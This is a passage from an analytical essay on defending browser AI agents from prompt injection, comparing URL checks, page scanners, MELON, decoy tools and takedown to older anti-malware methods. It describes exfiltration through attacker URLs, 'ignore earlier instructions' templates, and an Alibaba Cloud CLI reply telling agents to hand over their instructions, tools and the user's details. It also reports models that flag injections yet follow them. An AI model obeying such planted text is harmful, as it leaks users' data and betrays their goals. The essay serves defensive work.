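The purpose is to stop injections from stealing data through web addresses. An injection can direct the agent to an address on the attacker's server with private information, such as the user's email address, added to the end. The attacker can read that information in the server's log as soon as the agent requests the page. The crawler is very unlikely to have recorded an address containing one user's private details, so the agent cannot load it automatically.

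OpenAI applied the same mechanism to navigation in Atlas and in Deep Research, its research agent. Chrome similarly requires any address the model generates to be a known public one. Both checks are stronger than a blocklist against this kind of theft because they don't require a definition of a harmful page and can work against an attacker nobody has reported.

They are much weaker at keeping agents away from poisoned pages. OpenAI acknowledges that a page can pass its check and still have untrustworthy content. Most known poisoned pages would probably pass, since researchers found most of them in a public crawler's archive. An attacker who wants agents to find a page through a search engine also has good reason to let crawlers in. The check can also hold up harmless pages that no public crawler has seen, such as an order confirmation whose address is unique to one customer.

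Restricting agents to a list of vetted sites would keep them off an attacker's own pages. This is practical for an agent with a narrow job, such as checking stock at the same six suppliers, but far too restrictive for one that has to find the best kettle on the open web. Even the agent checking stock could still encounter an injection in a review on one of the six sites.

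## Scanning pages for hidden instructions

A scanner that checks each page as the agent opens it doesn't need an earlier report of the page, so it could catch an injection in a review posted that morning. But it has to tell poisoned pages from harmless ones. Google could do this for drive-by downloads with very few mistakes because the attack left evidence on the computer that loaded the page.

### How Google confirmed a drive-by download

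Google first ran pages through a lightweight filter, then visited the ones it flagged in a virtual machine. According to Provos and colleagues, the filter processed about a billion stored pages a day and sent about one in 1,000 harmless pages on to the virtual machine.

That is a low rate, but it comes to about a million pages a day. The second stage examined roughly that many addresses daily and found about 25,000 new malicious ones, so the great majority were not confirmed attacks. The filter's mistakes used Google's computing time but didn't block anyone's browsing.

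In the second stage, the system opened each page for about two minutes in a clean copy of Windows and watched for new processes (running programs), altered files, and changes to the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Provos and colleagues found that requiring both such changes and an antivirus match produced negligible false positives. Under this cautious rule, Google labelled almost 3.4 million further addresses only "suspicious", because they changed the machine in similar ways but didn't set off any antivirus program.

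Google's system could judge a page almost objectively, because merely opening a web page should not install and start a program. It did not have to understand the page or guess what its author wanted. Injections leave no such evidence, because an agent clicks, types and writes an answer whether it is following the user or an attacker. If the agent puts a particular kettle in the basket, the computer records the same clicks whether the kettle was the best match for the request or a planted review led the agent to it.

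### Running a test agent on the page

A defender could give the page to a test agent and watch what it does, but most injections fail. Chen and colleagues tried injections from their BrowseSafe++ collection on seven agents, and the original wording achieved the attacker's goal in only 0.49–4.00% of tasks. A single test run would therefore miss at least 96% of these injections. As *DriftNet* (2026) points out, an agent can read an injection and resist it, so the text appears in the record but the agent's behaviour doesn't change. The page then looks harmless, although another model might obey the injection.

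Google dealt with the equivalent problem by using an unpatched browser. The counterpart is a model that is easy to mislead, which is roughly how DataSentinel works. According to *MetaPI* (2026), it gives a specially trained model the suspicious text along with a question whose answer is known, and flags the text if the model answers incorrectly. But Google could choose a browser with known flaws, whereas nobody has a list of all the sentences that might mislead a model.

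The other difficulty is that the same action can be right for one task and wrong for another. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) handles this by running the agent twice at each step, once normally and once with a neutral prompt in place of the user's request. In the second run, the agent still receives everything it has retrieved. The system then compares the tool calls from the two runs, which are the model's instructions to use something like a browser or an email account. If the calls are similar, the retrieved text probably caused them, and the system raises an alarm.

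In the kettle example, an agent misled by an injection would try to email the user's address to a stranger in both runs. An agent doing its assigned task would compare prices only in the run with the user's request. The system also stores calls from earlier steps of the second run, because in the normal run the agent may finish part of the user's task before it obeys the injection.

Zhu and colleagues tested this defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Combined with an extra defensive prompt, it cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 0.32%, while the agent still completed 68.72% of its tasks. The test used fixed attacks and a model that is now old. The method requires a second run of the model at every step. Because it compares only tool calls, it would miss an injection that changed only the agent's recommendation.

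Decoy tools are a closer equivalent of Google's unexpected process. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes adding fake tools to the agent's list, such as an administrator's console, that no honest task would need. The paper treats any call to one as proof of an injection, but it is only strong evidence, since a confused model could conceivably call one by mistake. Decoys also catch only attackers who want such powers, and someone who wants to sell a kettle needs only the tools the agent already uses.

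### A test on pages that agents had read

The alternative is to judge the page by its text. BrowseSafe++, which Chen and colleagues at the AI company Perplexity published in October 2026, gives detailed evidence on how well this works.

The team started from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. An existing classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them, and searching for 25 text patterns brought the total to 1.15 million. After the team removed duplicates, three language models judged each page twice, and the team kept pages judged to contain an injection in at least four of the six votes. Only 58,036 pages (5.3%) passed. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, about 90% of the pages it flagged would have failed this check.

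The team then rewrote the pages to remove private information, left the injections unchanged, and made a matching copy of each page without the injection. The finished collection has 38,675 pairs, of which 32,187 contain injections from live websites and the rest come from an earlier benchmark. The matching copies prevent a detector from scoring well just by recognising the type of page, which it could do if most of the poisoned pages were forums and most of the harmless ones were news articles.

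The benchmark included a live injection only if the classifier or a text pattern flagged it and a majority of the models then voted to confirm it, so injections that looked like ordinary prose were less likely to be included. The benchmark therefore measures how well detectors find injections that other models can already recognise, and detection rates in practice may be lower.

Chen and colleagues trained two small detectors on part of the collection, one for text and one for screenshots, and named them BrowseSafe-Guard. They compared the text detector with sixteen general models that classified each page using a written policy. The table gives some of the results. Each cell shows the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct (100 is perfect), followed by the false-positive rate.

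| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 / 1.35% | 93.26 / 7.40% | 92.98 / 5.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 / 14.32% | 91.30 / 15.10% | 91.55 / 13.82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 / 20.99% | 88.96 / 21.21% | 89.67 / 19.13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 / 4.03% | 84.89 / 3.77% | 84.44 / 4.84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76 / 1.41% | 26.15 / 6.45% | 23.39 / 4.73% |

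Claude Opus 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-6 Astra but missed more attacks. Llama's low false-positive rates mean little, because it hardly flagged anything. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 25–30% of the pages.

BrowseSafe-Guard is also much cheaper than the frontier models. It costs about $0.18 per thousand pages on a rented processor, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for those models. At that price, a company could afford to scan every page its agents open. Each page takes 0.08 to 0.21 seconds, depending on the view.

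Performance depended on the page view, even though every injection appeared in all four. In Markdown, the models caught about 14–16 percentage points fewer of certain attacks, such as those that try to change the model's role or override the user's preferences, but only 4 points fewer of the injections that openly tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Screenshots were harder for some models, including GPT-5.4 nano, which scored 37.53 on them and 78.43 on its best text view. BrowseSafe-Guard's screenshot detector scored 93.32 with 6.08% false positives.

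Checking several views of a page can catch more attacks. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, caught 73.70% of attacks in its best view and 87.68% when a flag in any of the three text views counted. But that rule would also combine the false alarms from all three.

### Whether the scores carry over

BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage over the general models because it trained on pages from the same collection. Similar advantages have misled people about other detectors. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the text that agents receive from their tools. With thresholds set to allow 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

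PIGuard's training data explains much of this, since it contained 1,116 examples from BIPIA. It also contained most of the attack texts from another benchmark, InjecAgent, but as short prompts. When Liu placed those texts inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had trained on and 55.8% of the ones it had not, so training on an attack text did not help PIGuard detect it in a tool output. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training data in form.

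False alarms ranged from none to over 90% of harmless outputs. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had changed. At its default setting, it flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. Because a single flag can stop a task, it would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

Some newer detectors did much better. One from Horizon-Labs, trained on inputs like the ones agents receive, caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in a second agent benchmark, with almost no false alarms. But Liu's test data consisted of tidy simulated records, and web pages are messier. Nearly every detector also missed most of the injections that contained instructions for an unrelated but harmless task.

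### Flagging an injection and obeying it

A model's ability to recognise injections does not reliably protect it when it works as an agent. Across 11,035 cases, Chen and colleagues found that models had flagged 74% of the injections they followed.

In the detection test, the model only has to give a verdict on the page. In the task test, it is told to complete the user's request with the available tools and not to stop for confirmation, and nobody asks it whether the page is trustworthy. Evidently the knowledge that lets a model judge a page correctly does not always affect what it does during a task.

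The 74% overstates the problem for two reasons. First, some models flag so many pages that a flag is weak evidence of an injection. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, wrongly flagged 69% of harmless pages in the Markdown view, which this comparison used. Second, "following" included partial compliance, such as adopting a tone that only the injection had asked for. This may be why Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, although the original injections fully achieved their goal against it in only 2.05% of tasks.

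Models can flag an injection and still follow it. GPT-6 Astra did this on 1.59% of pages, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.83%. Better detection alone would not prevent this, so a detector's verdict should go to software that can withhold the page or stop the action.

Chen and colleagues tried the first option by putting BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent that used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The scanner blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections and cut the injections' success rate from 4.00% to 1.37%, though attackers who revised their injections succeeded far more often. It also blocked 6.93% of harmless pages, and the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 97.85% to 91.21%. If few pages contain attacks, users would lose many more tasks to the scanner than to injections.

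### When almost every page is harmless

Half of the pages in the BrowseSafe++ test contain an injection, compared with about eight in a million in the web archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched. When injections are that rare, a detector that does very well on the test can be nearly useless, because most of the pages it flags may be false alarms.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that looks for intruders on computer networks. Its example is a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98% would be false. The false-positive rate matters so much because nearly all the records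 are harmless.

The same calculation works for web pages. If *p* is the share of pages that are poisoned, *r* the share of those that the scanner catches (its recall), and *f* its false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose agents load ten million pages, about 81 of them poisoned. The table uses the BrowseSafe++ results for HTML, with recall calculated from the published scores.

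| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.35% | 79 | 135,000 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, stricter threshold | 97% | 0.83% | 78 | 83,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.32% | 78 | 1,430,000 |

At its normal threshold, about one in 1,700 of BrowseSafe-Guard's alarms would be real. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to about eight in a million for half of its alarms to be real.

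The archive figure is a lower bound, but even if poisoned pages were 100 times as common, only about one in 18 of the scanner's alarms would be real. Many of the known injections also hardly matter to agents, because they are in response headers or are meant only to deter scrapers.

Users would notice the false alarms because a task involves many pages. If an agent opens 20 pages and each has a 1.35% chance of a false alarm, about 24% of tasks would have at least one.

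Better detectors may already exist, but current tests are too small to show it. Several of the detectors in Liu's study flagged none of the 1,533 harmless outputs in one benchmark. Those detectors could still have a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, or about 20,000 false alarms in ten million page loads. A developer would need to test millions of harmless pages to confirm a rate of a few in a million.

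Google's filter also produced mostly false alarms, and a second stage removed them. A company could try the same by sending the 135,000 pages that BrowseSafe-Guard flags to Claude Opus 5.5. If the two models made their mistakes independently, about 5,400 false alarms and 63 true ones would remain. The real result would probably be worse, because a page that one model misclassifies is more likely to be misclassified by another. Google's second stage worked so well because it looked at a different kind of evidence, the state of the computer, while a second language model would only classify the same text again.

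### Checking before the agent acts

Parker describes a classifier in Chrome that checks every page the agent sees while the planning model works. If it flags content as written to turn the model against the user's goal, Chrome blocks actions based on that content. Chrome doesn't hold pages back during the check, so the model may already have read the injection, but it has not yet acted on it, for example by making a payment. Because the check runs during planning, it need not delay the agent much. Parker says that the classifier cannot flag everything and gives no figures for its accuracy.

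A developer could reduce false alarms further by scanning only before risky actions, such as paying, sending a message or deleting something. If, for example, one page load in 100 led to such an action, the scanner would check 100,000 pages instead of ten million, and BrowseSafe-Guard's false alarms would fall from 135,000 to 1,350.

True alarms would also fall, to fewer than one, if poisoned pages were no more common before risky actions than elsewhere. They should be more common there, because a successful injection may itself cause the action. If 4% of the poisoned pages caused a risky action, the scanner would raise about four true alarms, or roughly one for every 340 false ones, which is better than before but still a poor ratio.

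The agent may also have read the injection several pages before the risky action. If the scanner had to check the 20 pages leading up to each one, it might scan up to two million pages and raise 27,000 false alarms, which is still only a fifth of the original number.

The larger benefit is that each false alarm does less harm. A scanner that blocks pages can ruin a task, whereas one that runs before a payment can prompt the user instead. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, says that Chrome's agent requires human approval before any high-stakes action, so a false alarm would only add a warning to an approval request the user would see anyway.

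However, people would soon learn to ignore a warning that was false hundreds of times for every time it was right. Axelsson cites studies of industrial plants suggesting that operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its alerts are false. An alarm might therefore be more useful if it triggered a stricter automatic check of the action, such as whether a payment matches what the user asked for. Chrome's separate action-checking model already makes this kind of check, and it doesn't need to recognise an injection to do so.

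OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) also argues against relying on scanners. It says that they usually miss fully developed attacks, which resemble the tricks con artists use on people. It compares spotting such an attack to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI instead concentrates on the point where outside content could lead to a dangerous action, such as sending private information to a third party.

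Checks before risky actions don't catch an injection that only changes the agent's advice. If a planted review leads the agent to recommend a worse kettle and the user approves the purchase, the payment matches the request and every check passes. This gap is considerable because promotional injections are much more common than attempts at theft.

### Sharing signatures of known injections

Scanners can also look for the wording of known injections. Axelsson describes this approach, signature detection, as fast and effective against known attacks but weak against new ones. For injections, a signature could be a characteristic phrase or a template with a few variable words, and companies could share lists of signatures.

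The search by Khodayari and colleagues roughly indicates how such a list would perform. Their 3,963 phrases matched 20,350 of the 1.2 billion archived pages, and reviewers confirmed injections on 9,676 of those matches. The list therefore wrongly matched about nine pages in a million, roughly 1,500 times fewer than BrowseSafe-Guard. At these rates, ten million page loads would produce about 81 true alarms and 89 false ones, few enough for people to review.

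The list catches all 81 poisoned pages because the estimate of 81 came from the same search, so only the false alarms in that comparison are informative. The same caution applies to the finding that 54 templates cover 95% of known injections. The ten most common templates all tell the AI system to ignore or disregard its earlier instructions.

BrowseSafe++ suggests that agents encounter much more variety. It used a classifier as well as text patterns to find candidates, and only 11% of the poisoned pages have that kind of command as their main attack type. Each page has a single label, so others may contain the phrase too. But the live injections include 30,552 distinct texts, and new combinations of attack type, placement and goal kept appearing throughout 2026. About 11% of the injections contain no English, so an English phrase list would miss them.

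A shared list would still be a useful, simple defence against copied injections. But if it were public, attackers could check their wording against it before posting. Large agent companies could make that harder by sharing the list only among themselves, but smaller developers would then go without it.

Companies could instead share examples for training detectors, since detectors can generalise beyond exact wording. Liu's results suggest they would need to share whole pages, because PIGuard gained nothing from seeing attack texts on their own. But pages that users' agents read may contain names, messages and account details. Chen and colleagues masked personal information, had language models rewrite the pages, and had people inspect about a tenth of them. Just over half of the 58,036 live pages with confirmed injections remained after the rewriting and later quality checks.

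## Takedown, notification and arrests

Blocklists and scanners leave the poisoned page online, so they protect only the agents whose developers use them. Removing the page protects every visitor, including an agent with no defences. A site's owner can edit the page, a platform can delete a user's post, a hosting company can take the site offline, and the registrar that sold the domain name can suspend it. Police can arrest the person behind the attack. In ordinary web crime, whether any of them acted depended largely on their knowing about the page and having a reason to care.

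### How quickly phishing pages came down

In 2007, a bank that found a fake copy of its website usually had to ask someone else to remove it. The bank contacted the company that provided the web space if the page was on free web space, the internet provider if it was on a hacked computer, and the registrar if the criminal had registered a domain for the attack. Some of these companies acted at once, but others were slow.

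Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, checked reported phishing pages twice an hour for eight weeks. The 1,695 ordinary phishing sites they tracked stayed up for a median of 20 hours. The mean was 62 hours because a few lasted for weeks, one of them for more than seventeen. Sites that had gone before the first check were left out, so removal was often faster than these figures indicate.

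Some hacked servers published their visitor statistics, which let Moore and Clayton estimate how many people each site deceived. A typical site had about 18 victims if it came down within a day of the first report, and 8 more for each further day. The estimate is rough because only 20 sites had usable daily figures. By this estimate, a site that lasted the average 62 hours had about 30 victims, and removing it within a day would have spared only 12 of them.

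Late removal should do more good against a poisoned page than against a phishing site. Phishing sites depended on spam to bring in visitors, so an old site did little further harm once its spam had stopped. But a poisoned review can keep reaching agents for as long as people shop for the product.

Attackers could also replace the machines they lost. A gang known as "rock-phish" ran its fake bank sites through a pool of hacked machines and added new ones nearly as fast as defenders removed them. Its domains lasted 95 hours on average. Someone who posts injections doesn't need such a pool.

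### Why some pages came down faster than others

*The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) examined phishing sites that imitated two brands of one company. In January 2008, the company knew about 240 of these sites on free web space, and they lasted 4.3 hours on average. It had missed another 155, which lasted 115 hours on average. The missed sites may have differed in other ways, but the gap was almost the same for sites on hacked computers. Hosts were evidently willing to act once somebody told them.

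The researchers then compared phishing with other harmful content.

| Content | Who sought removal | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free web space, known to the company | The impersonated company | 4.3 hours | 0 hours |
| Fake escrow agents, which take payment for goods that never arrive | Volunteers | 222 hours | 24.5 hours |
| Sites recruiting people to launder stolen money | Volunteers, as a low priority | 308 hours | 188 hours |
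| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and national police | 719 hours | 288 hours |
| Illegal pharmacies on constantly changing hacked machines | Apparently almost nobody | 1,371 hours | 1,405 hours |

The law explains little of this pattern. No legislation set out how to request the removal of a phishing site, and courts were rarely involved. Child sexual abuse images stayed up far longer despite being illegal in nearly every relevant country, partly because hotlines reported them to the police of the country concerned instead of to the host. Hosting technology also mattered less than motive. Phishing sites lasted 96 hours on average, about a fourteenth as long as the pharmacies that used the same changing pool of machines.

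The money-laundering sites are the most worrying precedent for poisoned pages. They harmed every bank that phishing gangs attacked, but no bank tried to remove them, because none could be sure that the effort would help itself more than its competitors. Companies that run shopping agents face a similar problem with pages that trick those agents. If OpenAI gets such a page removed, Google's users benefit as much as OpenAI's. The fake DeBank site that Zscaler found is an exception, because the real DeBank has a strong reason to complain. Nobody has as strong a reason to pursue a review that leads agents to buy a mediocre product, except perhaps the makers of better ones.

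Hosts may also find complaints about injections hard to judge. Moore and Clayton describe two experiments in which researchers posted out-of-copyright texts and then complained that they infringed copyright. In one, a British provider removed an extract from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, while an American provider insisted on a sworn statement and left it up. In the other, seven of ten Dutch providers removed the text. A phishing page at least looks like a particular bank's site, but a host judging an injection would have to decide whether a hidden sentence was an attack, a joke or a notice to scrapers. Many hosts would presumably either ignore the complaint or delete whatever the complainant objected to.

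### Telling the owners of hacked sites

A hacked site's owner usually wants the harmful content gone but may not know it is there. Li, Ho and colleagues, in *Remedying Web Hijacking* (2016), followed 760,935 hijackings that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015. Owners had cleaned up 59.5% of them by the end of the study, but only 6.6% within a day and 41.2% within a month.

The type of warning made a large difference. When Google only labelled the site as possibly hacked in its search results, 43.4% of owners cleaned it up. When browsers also blocked visitors with a warning page and Google emailed the domain's registered contact, 54.6% did. Some owners had signed up for Google's Search Console, a free service for website owners, and received a direct message there with examples of the harmful code. Among them, the cleanup rate was 76.8% for scams and 82.4% for drive-by downloads.

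Google sent every owner some kind of warning, so the study had no true control group. Owners who sign up for Search Console may also be more capable than others. Li and colleagues checked this by looking at owners who had signed up but received no message. After two weeks, these owners' cleanup rate was only about four percentage points higher than that of owners who had never signed up. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the message itself.

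Attackers hijacked 12% of the cleaned-up sites again within 30 days, often because the owner had deleted the harmful code without fixing the vulnerability that let the attackers in. An owner who deletes a prompt injection from a hacked page could easily make the same mistake.

Owners would have more trouble noticing an injection. Li and colleagues cite a survey of more than 600 owners of hacked sites, in which 49% had learned of the hack from a browser warning on their own site and only 6% from their own monitoring. Browsers show no such warning for injections, and neither the owner nor a human visitor would see a line of hidden text. The closest precedent is hijacking that redirects visitors to another site, which may need only a short piece of code and often doesn't redirect the owner. Only 12% of sites hijacked this way recovered within 60 days.

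That leaves contacting site owners directly. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, which reports an experiment with 4,754 misconfigured websites, notes that earlier campaigns had struggled to reach site operators, win their trust and persuade them that the problem mattered. All three difficulties would probably be worse here. An unexpected email about hidden instructions to browsing agents sounds like a scam, and the owner may reasonably wonder why it matters if no customer has complained. A message through an existing channel such as Search Console would be more credible. Google already scans for injections, so it could send one, although it would first have to identify the owners who had written the text themselves.

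### What arrests did to exploit kits

In October 2013, Russian police arrested the creator of Blackhole, an exploit kit used in many drive-by downloads. Krebs on Security (2013) reports that they also arrested about a dozen people accused of helping to develop, sell or profit from the kit. Group-IB, a security company that assisted the investigation, said the creator had more than 1,000 customers.

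The effect was quick. Blackhole fell almost to zero after October 9, according to *Sweet Orange exploit kit was new king*, written later that month by Cisco's threat research team, Talos. The remaining copies contained exploits about a week and a half old, whereas Blackhole's author had previously changed them more often. A rival kit, Sweet Orange, grew by about 214% but disappeared around October 17.

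Other kits, such as Fiesta and Neutrino, became more active over the following months. But in its 2014 midyear report, Cisco still saw no clear leader and counted 87% fewer active exploit kits than before the arrest. Some of that decline may have had other causes. Most attacks at the time relied on flaws in Java, and Cisco noted that the version released in March 2014 had stronger security.

A kit called Angler eventually took Blackhole's place. According to The Register (2016), it grew steadily through 2015 and into 2016, then stopped abruptly in June. Russian police had just arrested about 50 people over Lurk, a banking Trojan that had spread through a variant of Angler. The timing suggests a connection, but SecurityWeek reported that it was unclear whether the same people ran Lurk and Angler or Angler's operators were lying low. The Register quotes a researcher who called all such explanations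 speculation.

Angler's customers soon moved elsewhere. Biasini, a researcher at Talos, found that most of the large "gates", the intermediate pages that sent visitors from hacked sites to a kit, had switched to two competitors, RIG and Neutrino. The prices of both reportedly rose. Neutrino led the market that summer, but by late September RIG was replacing it in several large campaigns (Loeb, 2016).

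The overall trade still shrank. Proofpoint's *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* reports that the exploit kit traffic the company observed fell by 96% between the start of April and June 2016. Angler's end cannot explain the whole drop, because Nuclear, another large kit, had also disappeared that spring. Biasini notes that Nuclear disappeared shortly after Talos and the security company Check Point had each published research on it, so exposure may sometimes have been enough to shut down a kit without an arrest.

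Customers could therefore replace a kit within weeks, but their options were fewer and more expensive. The arrests hurt because so many criminals relied on one author for fresh exploits. Poisoned pages have no comparable supplier. If police arrested a seller of the injection tools that Proofpoint saw advertised in 2026, customers would keep the texts they had already generated, and those texts would work until a model developer made them ineffective. Most of the injections found on the live web don't seem to come from any seller. Arrests look more useful against particular frauds, such as the fake licence fee, where investigators have payments and linked accounts to follow.

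### Who put the injection there

Takedown carries over well to some poisoned pages and hardly at all to others, depending on who wrote the text. On a hacked site, both the owner and the defender want the injected text removed, so the experience with sites hijacked for drive-by downloads applies, including the slow clean-up. Nobody knows how many injections are on hacked sites.

Platforms can delete comments and listings without the author's consent, and ordinary rules against spam or fake reviews would often justify it, even if they don't mention AI. In the archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, 25 platforms could have cleaned up all 2,058 pages where injections appeared in job advertisements and other contributed content. Injections in comments and similar posts were on only 127 pages, but removing them would have meant contacting 81 sites, some of which may have no active moderator.

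If the attacker runs the site, the defender has to go to the host or registrar. Since April 2024, contracts with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, have required registrars to act when they have good evidence of "DNS abuse". The definition covers malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (sending people to a fake site by tampering with address lookups) and spam that delivers any of these. The fake DeBank site counts as phishing. A page whose only harmful content is a sentence that misleads an AI system does not clearly fit any of these categories, so a registrar could decline to act without breaking the contract.

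Suspending a domain takes down every page on the site. This is appropriate for a scam shop but excessive for a forum with one malicious comment.

Site operators wrote most of the injections in the archive themselves and won't remove them just because someone reports them. An outsider would need some power over the operators to get them removed. Copyright law gives hosts a reason to remove infringing material after a complaint, because they may otherwise become liable for it, but there is no equivalent procedure designed for injections.

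Computer-misuse law might cover the worst cases. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. An instruction that got an agent to delete its user's files could arguably qualify. But a prosecutor would have to show that the author intended the damage, and a site owner could say that the instruction was a joke or a warning to scrapers. The defence could also point out that the agent fetched the page itself. An injection that merely recommends a product seems much less likely to qualify, though it might break consumer protection rules on misleading advertising.

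### Alibaba Cloud's requests to AI agents

Alibaba Cloud backed down in December 2026 after a customer made its prompt injection public. The customer, a developer in China, had been using an AI agent with the company's official command-line tool, a program that controls cloud services through typed commands, to make routine queries about storage, databases and billing. According to Cornelißen (2026), *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, on the night before December 1 some of the queries began to return a long block of English text addressed to the agent.

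The text told the agent to send back its name, model, task, instructions and list of tools, along with the computer's login name, its public network address and the email address attached to the developer's code. According to Cornelißen, the text said that the request would be refused if the agent did not comply, and that complying would unlock further requests. The data would have gone to an address on Alibaba's own domain.

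The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how the developer traced the text. The connection had a valid security certificate for Alibaba's domain. A different program received the same response, but only when its request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. These checks suggest that the text came from Alibaba's own servers, but they come from one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result.

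Alibaba Cloud confirmed the practice on December 2. It said that frequent calls by an AI agent had triggered a rule against automated abuse. The questions, it said, were meant to separate suspicious traffic from normal use, and it would use the answers only for security. It said that in future it would take such measures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and that "countermeasure information will no longer ...". The company didn't explain why a single request could also trigger the text. The developer's agent had not sent the data, but the company didn't say whether any other agent had.

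This was not a poisoned page, because the text arrived in a reply to a command rather than on the web. But it shows that address-based defences can do little when the operator is the source. The domain was genuine and the customer needed it, so no sensible blocklist would have included it and an allowlist would have let it through. Alibaba Cloud was also its own host, so there was nobody above it to send a takedown request to.

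Publicity worked within about two days. Alibaba Cloud sells to developers, who are unlikely to keep using a service that secretly queries their tools. The owner of a personal blog or an anonymous shop has much less to lose from bad publicity, so this case is probably a poor guide to how most operators would respond.

### The dispute over defensive injections

Alibaba Cloud's explanation is part of a wider argument about whether sites may use injections to defend themselves. Many owners pay to serve automated visitors that copy their work and bring them no readers. They usually object through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone, but Khodayari and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents do not consistently respect it. Blocking agents requires the site to recognise them, which most small publishers can't do. An injection can be a single line of text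 that costs nothing to add and is invisible to people reading the page. An owner might also argue that a well-built agent shouldn't obey instructions from strangers' pages anyway, so the injection will affect only badly built ones.

The text affects any agent that reads it, whether the agent is working for a company copying the whole site, a customer who wants one product, or someone who finds the site hard to use themselves. In Khodayari and colleagues' summarising test, small models followed injections far more often than closed-source ones. If that pattern holds for agents, the burden will fall on the wrong visitors, because a person with a cheap agent will get a ruined answer while a large company with a strong model will mostly be unaffected.

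Many of these injections are poor defences. Those meant only to make the output useless state no access rule that a well-meaning agent could follow. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that injections currently cause more friction than control, and they decline to take sides.

The requests differ greatly in how much they could harm the user. A site may turn away any visitor it likes, and a sentence asking AI systems to leave does no more than that. Asking an agent to reveal that it is one is also fairly mild. Some traps in the collection tell the agent to contact a particular address and report its model's name and the answer to a sum. This may interrupt the user's task, but the user doesn't lose any data. An instruction to delete files is more serious, even if the site's owner wrote it in anger at scrapers, because the files belong to someone who may only have asked the agent a question.

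Alibaba Cloud's text crosses that line. The company had a legitimate interest in stopping abuse and might reasonably have asked the customer for more information. But it had already blocked the requests, so a plain error message would have protected its servers just as well. Instead, it asked the customer's agent for personal details and working instructions that the queries didn't require, without consulting the customer.

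A host or platform could make the same distinction in its rules, so that defenders could complain about a page without guessing its author's motives. Like a blocklist with a narrow definition of harm, such a rule would not cover promotional text.

Khodayari and colleagues would prefer that sites and agents settle the matter through a machine-readable standard that sites can enforce, and they question whether robots.txt is expressive enough. Meanwhile, they place the main responsibility on agent developers, who choose the model, the page view and the tools. In line with that view, they sent the injections to the providers of the models they had tested and to companies that build filters for AI systems. Their public dataset contains the texts without the sites' addresses, so it can help a developer test an agent, but nobody can use it to get a page taken down.

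## Repairing and confining the agent itself

Taking down a poisoned page protects agents from that page alone. If a developer could stop an agent from obeying injections, the agent would be protected from all such pages, so the argument for reusing browser defences relies heavily on repair. Browser makers fixed many flaws, and drive-by downloads are now much rarer than when the Blackhole exploit kit was on sale. Repair may not be the only reason, because police arrested criminals and attackers found other methods over the same years.

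### Why mass drive-by infection declined

The main events are easy to date.

| Date | Event | Drive-by downloads at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | Google released Chrome with automatic updates and a sandbox, which keeps web content away from the rest of the computer | Common, and exploit kits were still spreading |
| 2011 | Google's blocklist produced about 3 million malware warnings a day | Blackhole became the leading kit by 2012 |
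| October 2013 | Russian police arrested Blackhole's creator | Cisco counted 87% fewer active kits by mid-2014 |
| March 2014 | Oracle released a version of Java with stronger security | Angler grew through 2015, after the arrest and the new Java |
| September 2015 | Chrome dropped the plugin interface that Java needed; Firefox followed in March 2017 | Angler was still growing |
| June 2016 | Angler disappeared after the Lurk arrests | Proofpoint saw kit traffic fall by 96% between April and June |
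| End of 2020 | Adobe stopped supporting Flash | Kits had become a minor threat |

Blocklists, automatic updates and sandboxes were all in use before Blackhole's peak years, so they weren't enough by themselves. They also protected only some users, since many people still used old versions of Internet Explorer and even careful users had to update Java separately.

Arrests and exposure probably caused the sudden fall in exploit-kit traffic in 2016, because people replace their software too gradually to have removed 96% of that traffic in a few months. Angler had filled the gap that Blackhole left, but no later kit grew to Angler's size, probably because more people had moved to software that was harder to attack. RIG survived largely by attacking Internet Explorer, which had fewer users every year. A new kit author in 2018 would have had far fewer vulnerable visitors to sell than Blackhole's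 author had in 2012.

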